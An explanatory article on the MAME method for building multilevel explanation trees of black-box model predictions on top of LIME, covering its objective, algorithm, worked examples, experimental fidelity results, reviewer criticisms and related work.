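# Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations (MAME), by Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri, Zhang and Dhurandhar

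## Explaining one prediction, a group of predictions and a whole model

Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations (MAME) is a method for explaining a machine-learning model's predictions without using its inner workings. It produces a tree of explanations. At the bottom, each case in a dataset has its own explanation. Further up, larger and larger groups of cases share explanations, and at the top a single explanation covers the whole dataset. Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy, Bhanukiran Vinzamuri, Yunfeng Zhang and Amit Dhurandhar, all at IBM Research, posted a preprint about the method in March 2020 and presented it that December at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

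*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* calls MAME a "meta-method" because it builds the tree on top of another technique, which must be able to explain single predictions. In all the paper's experiments, that technique is LIME, a widely used method from 2016.

Suppose a lender has trained a model on its past loans. The model takes an application (income, number of open credit accounts, length of credit history, missed payments) and returns the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender can submit any application, real or invented. The model may use hundreds of decision trees or several layers of a neural network, and reading through them would not tell a loan officer much. Whoever explains such a model treats it as a black box, querying it for predictions without using its internals, even if the lender has access to them.

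One applicant gets a predicted repayment probability of 0.41 and wants to know why. A local explanation is a short list of weighted features. Here, two recent missed payments lower the probability and a long credit history raises it. The list imitates the model only for applications close to this one. A group explanation is one list of weights for a set of applicants, such as everyone with a credit history shorter than two years. (Other authors call these cohort, regional or meso-level explanations.) A global explanation is one list for all applicants. All three have the same form and differ only in how many cases a single list has to fit.

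### How LIME explains one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME relies on the idea that a model can be very complicated overall and still be roughly linear close to any one case. It estimates this local linear behavior by experiment.

LIME first needs a description of the case in parts that a person would recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. The model itself may use something different, such as long vectors of numbers that stand for words. LIME therefore keeps both the original case, x, which the model takes as input, and a simplified version, x′, which is a string of ones and zeros that records which parts are present.

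1. **Alter the case.** LIME makes many copies of x′ and switches off some of the parts in each, choosing at random both how many parts to keep and which ones. Words disappear from the text, or patches of the image turn grey.
2. **Query the model.** It turns each altered copy z′ back into a full input z and records the model's prediction f(z).
3. **Weight the answers by closeness.** Each copy gets the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance (cosine distance for text, for instance) and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. A copy at distance σ counts for about 0.37, and a copy at twice that distance for about 0.02, so remote copies hardly affect the result.
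4. **Fit a sparse linear model.** LIME looks for a linear function g that makes the weighted squared error, Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², as small as possible while using at most K features. Trying every combination of K features would take too long. LIME picks the features with the lasso, a form of regression that drives most weights to exactly zero, and then estimates the weights of the chosen features by least squares.
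5. **Read off the weights.** A positive weight means that the feature pushed this prediction up, a negative weight that it pushed the prediction down.

For tables of numbers, like the loan data, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues use nearly the same method. They perturb the numbers at random and fit the weights directly to the values, without converting them to ones and zeros.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduce LIME with an example in which a model predicts that a patient has the flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge and decide whether to trust the prediction.

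Their newsgroup example is more telling because the explanation exposes a bad model. They trained a classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that could not be seen from its accuracy.

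LIME has limits that follow from its design. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain why, since the tone is in every patch. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no linear function will approximate it well there. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can at least measure how poorly the linear function fits the model on the altered copies and show the result to the user.

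### Why neither end is enough

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. The flu example concerns a single prediction. A lender deciding whether to deploy a model has to judge the whole model, and local explanations help with that only if somebody reads enough of them.

Explanations of single predictions are often quick to compute. Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies. An image network took about ten minutes per prediction. At three seconds each, a lender could explain 10,000 applications in a little over eight hours. But a person who spent one minute reading each explanation would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks, and would still have to work out what the 10,000 explanations have in common. To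 address this, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a companion method, SP-LIME, which picks a small, varied set of cases for the user to inspect. The user reads far fewer explanations, but each is still fitted to the model's behavior near one case.

A single global explanation has the opposite defect, because it can hide differences in how the model treats groups of applicants. Suppose that in the lender's model, each additional open account raises the predicted probability of repayment by 3 percentage points for people with long credit histories and lowers it by 3 points for people who are new to credit. If the two groups are equally common and hold similar numbers of accounts, a linear explanation fitted to everybody gives open accounts a weight of about zero. A reader would conclude that the model ignores open accounts, which is false for every applicant. If there are nine established borrowers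 for every newcomer, the weight is about +2.4, which is tolerable for the established borrowers but has the wrong sign for the newcomers, who probably need an explanation most.

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that local and global fidelity differ. A feature can matter a great deal overall and not at all near a given case, or the other way round. An explanation that was faithful everywhere would also be faithful locally, but they regard finding one that people can understand as an unsolved problem for complex models.

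In the loan example, two lists of weights would be enough, one for each kind of applicant. A lender who already suspected the split could get them by dividing applicants by length of credit history and fitting a linear model to each group. A method that finds the groups by itself would be useful in the harder case, where nobody knows where the split is or how many splits there are. The groups add little if the black box behaves almost linearly across the whole dataset, because the global explanation is then already good.

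### The case for levels in between

Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues open by arguing that people usually communicate by starting with the general picture and moving to particulars in steps. A customer who phones a service provider first hears a recorded menu of broad categories, then narrower questions, and reaches a person only if the problem persists. The preprint of *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) adds more everyday examples. A speaker gives background before details. A patient fills in a form about family history and then one about personal history, sees a nurse, and then sees the doctor, who may order tests.

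The analogy is slight evidence that people understand a model better when they get explanations at several levels. Its references include a web page of conversation tips and a business book on difficult conversations, and neither addresses that claim. The analogy does explain why the method produces a tree, which lets people start at the top and go down only as far as they need to.

Ramamurthy and colleagues also cite a 2018 explainability challenge run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company, on data about home-equity credit. By their account, FICO expected entrants to supply insight at "the intermediate class level" as well as local explanations. This shows that at least one company with a commercial interest in credit models wanted explanations that cover more than one case but not all of them. It is weaker support for MAME in particular, because a class in this field normally means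 an outcome, such as "repaid" or "defaulted", and explaining each outcome doesn't require a search for hidden groups.

Their remaining argument, the most substantial of the three, is legal. They cite the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri for the view that local and global explanations alone may not satisfy the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. The work they cite, *Multi layered Explanations from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in the GDPR* (Malgieri and Kaminski, 2020), describes explanation as a continuing process with several layers, including general information about the algorithm, "group-based explanations", and the legal justification of individual decisions. The process depends on the data protection impact assessment, a review that Article 35 of the GDPR requires of organisations whose use of personal data carries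 high risks.

In the journal version, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR* (2021), Kaminski and Malgieri argue that much of the legal literature had focused too narrowly on whether the GDPR gives individuals a right to an explanation. The law combines individual rights with oversight of whole systems, and they want organisations to use the impact assessment deliberately to connect the two, by producing explanations at several layers. According to *Award-Winning Papers*, a summary from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the intended audiences range from oversight bodies and auditors to individuals, and the assessment should address discrimination, bias and unfairness.

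Given those aims, the groups that Malgieri and Kaminski have in mind are most likely groups of people whom a system affects and might treat unfairly. A group in MAME is a set of cases for which one list of feature weights imitates the model acceptably, and it may not coincide with a group of that kind. Women who apply for loans could be spread across every group in the tree, and then no single group explanation would tell an auditor how the model treats women. A user can specify in advance that certain cases should have similar explanations, which brings the two kinds of group closer together but builds in a grouping that the auditor may have wanted to test. MAME's explanations for individuals are an imperfect match too, since a list of feature weights describes how a model behaves but does not legally justify a decision.

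*Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports a ruling on the individual layer by the Court of Justice of the European Union, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that whoever is responsible for such a decision must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data were used and how, and that merely handing over an algorithm is not enough. It suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far changes to their data would have altered the result. A local explanation comes fairly close to this, and the holding does not require explanations of groups. The legal case for the middle levels therefore still rests mainly on Kaminski and Malgieri's reading of the GDPR as a whole.

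### The idea of MAME

Other researchers had tried to connect local and global explanations before 2020. Ramamurthy and colleagues object that earlier work tended to use separate models for the two, which can contradict each other. They mention one proposal similar to theirs, by Dino Pedreschi and colleagues, to cluster local explanations, in the form of rules, into a tree that leads from local to global. But it came without an explicit algorithm, and Ramamurthy and colleagues expected the tree's upper levels to match the black-box model less closely, because clustering finished explanations involves no further check against the model's predictions.

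MAME requires explanations to match the black box at every level, from single cases to the whole dataset. It starts with a separate LIME explanation for each case, then adds a penalty for differences between explanations that should be similar, and increases the penalty in small steps. Each explanation must still imitate the black box around its own case. The explanations stay separate while the penalty is weak and begin to coincide as it grows, usually starting with those that can agree with little loss of accuracy. Cases whose explanations have merged stay together from then on. These mergers form the explanation tree, with the single cases as its leaves and the whole dataset at its root. A lender who wants four explanations reads the tree at the level where four groups remain, and a new applicant receives the explanation that belongs to the most similar applicant in the training data.

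## How MAME builds its tree

MAME computes the explanations of all cases together by solving one minimisation problem. The strength β of the problem's fusion penalty controls how similar the explanations of linked cases have to be.

### The objective

Write θᵢ for the list of feature weights that explains case i. For a given β, Ramamurthy and colleagues choose the lists θ₁, …, θₙ that make this sum as small as possible:

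Σᵢ Σ_z πᵢ(z) · (f(z) − g(z)·θᵢ)² + Σᵢ αᵢ‖θᵢ‖₁ + β · Σ_{i<j} wᵢⱼ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖₂

The squared errors measure how badly each list imitates the black box around its own case. The symbols f, z and π mean the same as in LIME, with πᵢ measuring closeness to case i. The α part is the lasso's penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights, which keeps each explanation short. The β part is the fusion penalty. For each pair of cases linked with weight wᵢⱼ, it adds β · wᵢⱼ times the distance between their lists.

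The merging depends on the fusion penalty using the plain distance between two lists rather than its square. A plain distance pulls the lists together with constant strength until they are identical, whereas the pull of a squared distance weakens as they approach each other, so they would get close without meeting.

MAME applies the map g to the features before weighting them. Ribeiro and colleagues used g for LIME's linear model itself. Three of the paper's four NeurIPS reviewers asked what g was. In the experiments, it leaves numbers unchanged and gives each category its own column, with a one if the category applies and a zero if not. A user could choose a different map, such as one that takes the logarithm of income, but has to choose it in advance because MAME doesn't learn g.

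At β = 0, the problem splits into n separate regressions, one per case. Each is LIME's weighted regression with its sparsity penalty, so the leaves of the tree are LIME explanations. At very large β, all cases connected by a chain of links share one explanation. Two parts of the dataset with no link between them would never merge, so Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues assume that the links connect all the cases.

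Between these extremes, the squared errors determine how large a penalty is needed to change an explanation. A small penalty is enough to move a weight if the move hardly worsens the imitation of the black box around a case, but a larger one is needed if the imitation gets much worse. The Two Step method clusters finished LIME explanations without using these errors, so it treats equal changes in the weights alike, however much they worsen the imitation.

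### Three cases worked by hand

In a simple example, three cases with one feature have LIME weights of 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0. Moving a weight by d adds a penalty of d², and there is no sparsity term. Links of weight 1 join case 1 to case 2 and case 2 to case 3.

Each link pulls with strength β, and moving a case a distance d from its starting value creates a resistance of 2d. Case 1 therefore moves up by β/2 and case 3 moves down by β/2. Case 2 stays at 1.2 because its two links pull in opposite directions. Case 1 reaches case 2 at β = 0.4. From then on, the two move together with twice the resistance of a single case and only one link pulling on them, so they sit at 1.1 + β/4. They meet case 3, which is at 3 − β/2, when β is about 2.53.

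| β | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Refitted explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.0, 1.2, 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 for the pair, 3.0 for case 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.475 | 1.475 | 2.25 | 1.1 for the pair, 3.0 for case 3 |
| 2.53 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 for all |

The last column shows why MAME refits each group after determining its members. At β = 1.5, the penalty raises the pair's value to 1.475, although 1.1 best matches the black box for those two cases. Refitting without the penalty restores 1.1.

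Now suppose that the black box is more sensitive around case 1, so that moving its weight by d increases the fitting error by 10d². Case 1 then rises by only β/20, so case 3 reaches 1.2 first. Cases 2 and 3 merge at β = 3.6, even though their LIME weights are nine times as far apart as those of cases 1 and 2. A method that used only the three weights would pair cases 1 and 2.

### The algorithm

With thousands of cases and dozens of features, nobody can track the merges by hand. The squared errors and each penalty are easy to minimise separately but awkward to minimise together, because the penalties have kinks. MAME uses ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers), which gives each penalty its own copy of the quantities it acts on, minimises the parts in turn, and gradually forces the copies to agree. The paper's Algorithm 1 runs as follows.

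1. MAME makes and queries altered copies as LIME does, but only ten per case on the public datasets.
2. It sets β to 10⁻¹⁰ and puts every case in a group of its own.
3. It makes one ADMM pass. This updates the explanations by least squares, shrinks a copy of the weights towards zero for the sparsity term, shrinks the differences across links for the fusion penalty, and updates a running tally of how far the copies disagree.
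4. Wherever the difference across a link has fallen below 10⁻⁶, it merges the groups that contain the two cases.
5. It multiplies β by 1.01 and returns to step 3, until the differences have practically vanished across all links.
6. It refits one explanation for each group in the tree, using the altered copies of all the group's members and no fusion penalty.

Because β starts so low and grows by 1% per pass, it takes about 2,300 passes to reach 1. The two merges in the worked example would be about 185 passes apart.

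*Supplement for Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* gives the computation for one pass as O(pn(p + n)), where n is the number of cases, p is the number of features, and the number of links is proportional to n. If there are many more cases than features, doubling the number of cases roughly quadruples the computation. The n² term most likely comes from multiplying the explanations by a table with a row for each case and a column for each link. Each column has only two non-zero entries, so code that skips the zeros should avoid much of that work.

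An exact method would repeat the ADMM updates at every value of β until they converged. MAME instead makes a single pass at each value, a shortcut from Weylandt, Nagorski and Allen (2019), *Dynamic Visualization and Fast Computation for Convex Clustering via Algorithmic Regularization*. Convex clustering groups data points with the same kind of fusion penalty, and the shortcut works because solutions for neighbouring values of β are nearly the same. Theorem 3.1 in the MAME paper adapts their guarantee. It shows that the average gap between the quick and exact solutions over the path goes to zero as the step factor approaches 1 and the starting β approaches 0. For convex clustering, Weylandt and colleagues proved the stronger result that the largest gap also goes to zero.

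The theorem is less secure for MAME than for convex clustering, where each β has exactly one best solution. When MAME has ten altered copies and 22 features, as in the home-equity credit data, many lists of weights fit the copies equally well. Ramamurthy and colleagues cite a more general result on ADMM to deal with this, but their proof that solutions vary smoothly with β still treats the fit as a plain squared distance. They also compared the quick and exact methods on a dataset of car fuel consumption. The quick solutions approached the exact ones as the step size shrank, and took about a tenth of the time at every step size tested.

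A tree can miss merges or their order even when the weights agree closely. Weylandt and colleagues tested a fixed step factor of 1.01, the value MAME uses, on gene activity in 438 breast-cancer patients and on word counts from 841 texts. It recovered 42% and 23% of the successive groupings, respectively. A variant that backtracks to isolate each merge recovered all of them, but MAME's algorithm doesn't backtrack. When several merges happen in one pass, its tree skips the groupings in between. This would affect a lender who wants four explanations only if the number of groups skipped four, for example by jumping from six to three.

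The reviewers worried more about how MAME sets α. It tunes a separate α for each case so that each leaf has a fixed number of non-zero weights, five on the public datasets. One reviewer called this strange and apparently very inefficient, and asked what would happen if all the α values were equal. The meta-review urged Ramamurthy and colleagues to describe the resulting limits on scale. In the published version, they reply that the tuning happens only once, at the leaves, and that they do it efficiently with a method that traces the whole path of lasso solutions. That largely meets the objection about time, since tuning once per case probably takes little time compared with thousands of passes over the whole dataset. They do not report a run with equal α values. The tuning also controls the number of non-zero weights only at β = 0, and a group's explanation could need more or fewer.

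### Do linked explanations ever move apart?

In Lemma 3.2, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues state that the explanations of two linked cases never move apart as β grows. If that were true, merged cases could never separate, and the exact solutions would form a tree by themselves.

Their proof sketch is by contradiction. If some linked pair moved apart at a higher β, the fit and sparsity terms would have to improve enough to offset the larger penalty, but then the new solution would already have been better at the lower β. The argument leaves out the other pairs, which can move together by more than this pair moves apart.

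What the argument does prove concerns the total. Let F be the fit and sparsity terms combined, and P the weighted sum of all distances across links. Let F₁ and P₁ be their values at the solution for β₁, and F₂ and P₂ their values at the solution for a larger β₂. Each solution is the best one for its own β, so

F₁ + β₁P₁ ≤ F₂ + β₁P₂ and F₂ + β₂P₂ ≤ F₁ + β₂P₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (β₂ − β₁)(P₂ − P₁) ≤ 0, so P cannot grow.

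The distance between two cases can grow even when the weighted total falls. In one counterexample, three cases start with weights 0, 1 and 10, with the same squared-error fit as before. A link of weight 1 joins cases 1 and 2, and a link of weight 5 joins cases 2 and 3. At β = 1, case 1 moves up to 0.5 and case 3 moves down to 7.5. The links pull case 2 down with a force of 1 and up with a force of 5, so it moves up to 3. The weighted total falls from 46 to 25, but the distance between cases 1 and 2 grows from 1 to 2.5, so the lemma is false as stated.

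This example does not cover equal link weights, which the experiments on public data use. With one feature and a chain of equally weighted links, no distance can grow, because a case's pull towards one neighbour is never weaker than the opposing pull from the other. This reasoning does not apply to several features, where the pulls come from different directions and changing one weight can affect the best value of another.

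MAME always outputs a tree, because step 4 of the algorithm merges groups and no step splits them. If two explanations separated after a merge, the tree would still show their cases together, and the refit would give them a common list. Because the lemma fails, being in the same group means only that the cases had the same explanation at some value of β, not necessarily at all higher ones.

Research on convex clustering had found such separations before MAME. In *Clusterpath*, Hocking, Joulin and colleagues (2011) gave an example of four points in a plane that merge and later split under the type of distance MAME uses. They proved that splits are impossible when every pair has a link of weight 1 and the penalty adds up absolute differences feature by feature, but MAME uses a different penalty and, by default, a different graph. In *Recovering Trees with Convex Clustering*, Chi and Steinerberger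 (2018) proved that the path is a tree if the link weights already encode one, with strong links inside the smallest groups and much weaker links at each level above. They sketch an extension to other measures of fit, which could well include MAME's, but a user would have to know the tree in advance to set such weights.

Researchers disagree about how often splits happen. Weylandt and colleagues found them only in "pathological situations", while Zhang and Terada (2025), in *Tree-Guided L1-Convex Clustering*, describe them as common. Zhang and Terada prevent splits by requiring merged points to stay equal in all later steps. Touw, Groenen and Terada (2022), in *Convex Clustering through MM*, likewise replace merged points with a single point. MAME could do the same. Its explanations would then match its tree, and it would have fewer explanations to update.

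### The prior knowledge graph

The links and their weights form the prior knowledge graph, which the user supplies. In one of the paper's studies, an expert chose the links. Without an expert, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues sort the cases by the black box's prediction and link each case to the next with weight 1. For example, 1,000 applicants would form a single chain with 999 links.

"Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations" acknowledges that the graph biases the tree, "particularly in the lower levels". With this chain, the graph restricts the tree at every level. Groups merge only across links, so every group is an unbroken run of cases in the order of their predictions. Dividing loan applicants into four groups, for example, amounts to setting three cut-off points on the predicted probability of repayment.

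This matters for the lender whose model gives open accounts a positive effect for established borrowers and a negative one for newcomers. If both kinds of applicant get predictions around 0.6, they alternate along the chain. Two newcomers cannot merge until the established borrowers between them have joined the same group. With the default graph, MAME can separate the two kinds of applicant only if the model also gives them different predictions.

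A reviewer of the paper objected that the same prediction can have very different explanations, and proposed linking cases with similar features instead. In the published version, Ramamurthy and colleagues defend the chain by saying that it enforces a "simple observation", that similar predictions must have similar explanations, and that it gave good results. The observation is not true in general, as the loan example shows, so their defence depends on the results. They mention a graph based on the cases' features as an option they did not explore, and expect it to work if cases that are similar under some measure also have similar explanations.

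Later work on convex clustering suggests that MAME's choice of a chain needs more testing. In *Affinity Graph Connectivity in Convex Clustering*, Rosen and Xu (2026) simulated 100 points around four centres and linked each point to its k nearest neighbours, for every k from 2 to 99. They recovered the four clusters best with k at about 20. With fewer links, the graph had bottlenecks, meaning links that carry most of the connection between two parts of the data. With many more, too many links joined points from different clusters. Every link in MAME's chain is a bottleneck, since cutting any one disconnects the graph. Rosen and Xu clustered data points, not explanations, so their best k does not transfer to MAME, but their advice to tune the graph along with the penalty does.

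Another reviewer called the need for a graph the method's "biggest Achilles heel". Real datasets rarely come with one, and a wrong graph could produce groups that users trust only because they look tidy. The chain provides a graph when the dataset has none. For the risk of a wrong graph, the published paper only warns users to construct it carefully, from domain knowledge or by experiment. The fit term offers some protection by delaying merges between cases whose explanations really differ, but it can't prevent them, since every connected case eventually joins the root. Leaving out the link between two cases doesn't keep them apart either, because they can still merge through the cases between them. A user who suspects a bad merge can compare how closely the group's refitted explanation and its members' own explanations match the black box.

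## How faithful the explanations are, compared with other uses of LIME

To find out how closely MAME's explanations match the black box, Ramamurthy and colleagues compared them with two other ways of condensing local explanations.

To select cases, SP-LIME first gives each feature an importance score based on the sizes of its weights in all the local explanations. It then adds cases one at a time, each time choosing the case whose explanation adds the greatest total importance from features not used in the explanations already chosen. It doesn't check whether a chosen explanation fits any other case.

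Two Step clusters finished LIME explanations into a tree, using the same links as MAME and raising β in the same way. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues adapted MAME's code to run it. Each group's explanation is the median of its members' LIME explanations.

All three methods explain a new case by reusing the explanation of an earlier one. MAME and Two Step use the explanation of the nearest training case (by Euclidean distance), at whichever level the user has chosen. SP-LIME has to use the nearest of its selected cases, which may be far away if there are only a few. Euclidean distance also depends on units. If a lender records income in dollars and credit history in years, the nearest applicant is in practice the one with the most similar income, so someone new to credit could get the explanation of an established borrower.

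### Three measures of fit

Infidelity compares the change in a model's output with the change an explanation predicts. Suppose the model gives an applicant a repayment probability of 0.70 and a baseline input 0.40, a change of 0.30. Multiplying the explanation's weights by the differences between the applicant's features and the baseline's gives a predicted change of, say, 0.20. The infidelity is then (0.20 − 0.30)² = 0.01. Ramamurthy and colleagues use a baseline with zero for every numerical feature and the rarest category for every categorical feature.

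Generalized fidelity measures how well the explanations, used as formulas, reproduce the black box's predictions on new cases. It is an R², so 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always giving the average prediction, and a negative value is worse than that.

The third measure, feature-importance correlation, applies only to random forests, which provide an importance score for each feature. Ramamurthy and colleagues add up each feature's absolute weights over all cases and all levels of the explanation tree, take the square root, and correlate the results with the forest's scores. Because the calculation ignores signs, a set of explanations with every sign wrong could still score perfectly.

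### The results

The five datasets are Auto MPG (the fuel consumption of 392 cars), Retention (1,200 synthetic employee records), HELOC (1,000 applicants for home-equity credit), Waveform (5,000 artificial noisy waves) and ATIS (5,871 queries from airline customers, described by 128 features). On each dataset, Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a random forest of 100 to 500 trees and a neural network with three or four hidden layers.

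| Dataset and model | Infidelity: SP-LIME | Two Step | MAME | R²: SP-LIME | Two Step | MAME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto MPG, forest | 38.91 | 37.02 | 37.2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Retention, forest | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| HELOC, forest | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Waveform, forest | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| ATIS, forest | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
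| Auto MPG, network | 593.86 | 493.33 | 491.06 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Retention, network | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| HELOC, network | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Waveform, network | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| ATIS, network | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

MAME has the lowest infidelity, or ties for the lowest, in seven of the ten settings. Its infidelity is on average 11% lower than SP-LIME's for forests and 34% lower for networks, but only 2% and 8% lower than Two Step's. Almost all of the 11% reduction comes from the synthetic Retention data, where MAME's infidelity is less than half of SP-LIME's. The average reduction for the other four forests is about zero.

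MAME has the best generalized fidelity in five of the ten settings and the second best in the other five. For forests, its R² is on average 27% higher than SP-LIME's and 14% higher than Two Step's, and for networks it is 34% and 10% higher, respectively. The table makes SP-LIME look better than it was, because Ramamurthy and colleagues counted negative values as zero. SP-LIME had negative values in six settings, which led them to call it unreliable.

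For the network on the HELOC loan data, MAME has the highest R² of the three methods, but it is only 0.25, so the explanations account for a quarter of the variation in the model's predictions. For the forest on the same data, SP-LIME does better than MAME on both measures.

The importance correlations are nearly the same across methods, averaging 0.83 for plain LIME, 0.84 for MAME and 0.85 for Two Step over the five forests.

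Infidelity depends heavily on the baseline. For the network on the car data, MAME's explanations have an R² of 0.83 on real cars, but their infidelity of 491 corresponds to a typical error of about 22 miles per gallon, which would make them useless. If the features are in their original units, the baseline is a car with no weight and no horsepower, and a linear explanation fitted around real cars need not be accurate for it. A reviewer of the MAME paper asked for a discussion of the measure's limits, but the published version doesn't include one.

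The averages also cover every level of the tree and, for SP-LIME, every possible number of selected cases. With 800 training cases, as in HELOC, only 10 of the 800 possible selection sizes are ten or fewer. MAME and Two Step start from the same LIME explanations, so their averages include levels where they can hardly differ. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues conclude that MAME is more faithful "when one desires few explanations", but they do not report scores for the levels with few groups. MAME's advantage at those levels could be larger than the averages suggest, or it could be absent.

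Reviewers also noticed how close Two Step came and asked for confidence intervals. The published results are averages over five splits of the data, except for ATIS, which has a fixed split. They have no confidence intervals, so a difference such as 0.17 against 0.18 may be noise. One reviewer asked for a comparison with a plain linear model, to see whether the black boxes were needed, and another wanted more on MAPLE, a 2018 method that gives local explanations and detects global patterns but does not find or explain groups. The experiments include neither a plain linear model nor MAPLE.

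MAME has a clearer advantage in running time. On ATIS, it took about 2 hours, Two Step about 3, and SP-LIME about 48. On the three smallest datasets, every method finished in about ten minutes or less. SP-LIME's 48 hours probably include selections of every size up to the whole training set, whereas a user who wanted four cases would need only the local explanations and four rounds of selection. To save time, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues used only the first 1,000 of about 10,000 HELOC applicants. If MAME's running time grew quadratically from ten minutes for 1,000 applicants, the full set would take as much as 17 hours.

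### The tree or the refit

Unlike Two Step, MAME queries the black box both when forming groups and when refitting their explanations. The experiments don't test these two differences separately, so MAME's small lead could come entirely from the refitting.

The refit may account for the difference between MAME and Two Step. On HELOC, each local explanation has five non-zero weights out of 22. The median weight of a feature is zero unless at least half of the group's members use that feature, so the median explanation of a large and varied group can be almost empty. The problem should be worse on ATIS, with five weights out of 128. Refitting Two Step's groups to the black box and explaining MAME's groups by medians would settle the question, but Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues report neither run.

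Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, made a cleaner comparison with a method of their own. They were concerned about leakage, which occurs when LIME's altered copies of a case near the edge of a group fall outside it and the model's behavior there affects the group's explanation. CohEx picks centre points at random and assigns each case to the nearest one to form groups. It recomputes the local explanations using only data from within each group, averages them, and looks for better centres, repeating this until the groups stop improving. The baseline closest to Two Step uses the same clustering algorithm as CohEx but computes the local explanations once and clusters them once, so the difference between them is the recomputation.

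Meng and colleagues measured leakage by randomising some of the model's outputs outside each group and recording how far the group's explanation moved. On synthetic patient data explained with LIME, it moved by 0.005 with CohEx and 0.016 with the baseline. On bicycle rentals explained with SHAP, another local method, it moved by 0.50 with CohEx and 3.19 with the baseline. Members' explanations were also closer to their group's average with CohEx, with an error of 0.32 on the rental data, compared with 0.48 for the baseline.

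These results support returning to the model once groups exist, which MAME's refit does in a simpler way, but they do not show that MAME's tree is better than Two Step's. Meng and colleagues neither cite nor test MAME, and their error measures how well explanations agree with each other. Explanations can agree even if they all fit the model badly. MAME does nothing to keep altered copies inside a group, so it has some leakage too, though probably little if the copies stay close to their originals.

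CohEx's groups are unstable. Meng and colleagues compared repeated runs on the rental data using an index that is 100% for identical groupings and about zero for chance agreement. CohEx scored 44%, while REPID, which splits the data with a decision tree, scored 100%. Ramamurthy and colleagues do not report how much MAME's groups change between runs, but this is worth checking because MAME relies on LIME.

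### Ten altered copies per case

Two LIME explanations of the same case can differ simply because LIME drew different altered copies of it. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, list 48 variants of LIME, 20 of which address this instability. They point out that a user who sees an explanation change cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method caused the change.

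MAME's experiments are especially vulnerable to this because they use only ten altered copies per leaf to fit as many as 128 weights, whereas LIME uses 5,000 copies by default. The sparsity penalty still produces a short list, but the five features on it may depend largely on which copies were drawn.

Ramamurthy and colleagues chose ten copies per case because larger samples would slow the code. But their formula for the computation needed in each pass over the data does not include the number of copies, so more copies should mainly slow the preparation and the final refits. Ten copies for each of 800 HELOC training cases make 8,000 queries, fewer than LIME would use by default to explain two applicants.

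With only ten copies per case, fidelity can rise towards the root, although one reviewer expected it to fall because one explanation has to fit more and more cases. A group of 50 cases has 500 copies for its refit, so its explanation is much less noisy than any member's. Real neighbouring cases may also represent the data better than random alterations of one case. MAME could therefore beat plain LIME partly by giving each explanation more data. Rerunning MAME with several hundred copies per leaf would show how much of the benefit remains.

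Ramamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that if the local explainer is inaccurate or not robust, users should treat the whole tree with caution, and that the remedy is a better local explainer, for instance one with better-chosen neighbourhoods. Some of the variants that Knab and colleagues list could help, such as S-LIME, which estimates how many perturbed copies of the input are needed for a stable explanation.

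### When a new case can borrow an explanation

The nearest-case rule has no cut-off, so an unusual applicant receives the explanation of the nearest training case even if that case is very different. Two of MAME's developers later worked on this problem for local explanations in general. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that searches for the largest box around a case within which the case's explanation stays acceptable.

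Their algorithm samples points in a box and compares the explanation's output with the model's. If the largest gap is within a set tolerance, it tries a bigger box; otherwise, it tries a smaller one. Because it only samples, it can miss a point where the gap exceeds the tolerance, but the chance of this shrinks exponentially with the number of queries.

On the HELOC data, with a tolerance of 25 percentage points, Dhurandhar and colleagues covered the dataset with about one LIME explanation for every ten applicants. This used less than 20% of the queries LIME needs by default to explain every applicant. They counted an applicant as covered when the 60% of features that LIME ranked highest fell inside the box. When they required 80%, almost no applicant was covered by another applicant's explanation. They also left out the few applicants whose own explanation missed the tolerance.

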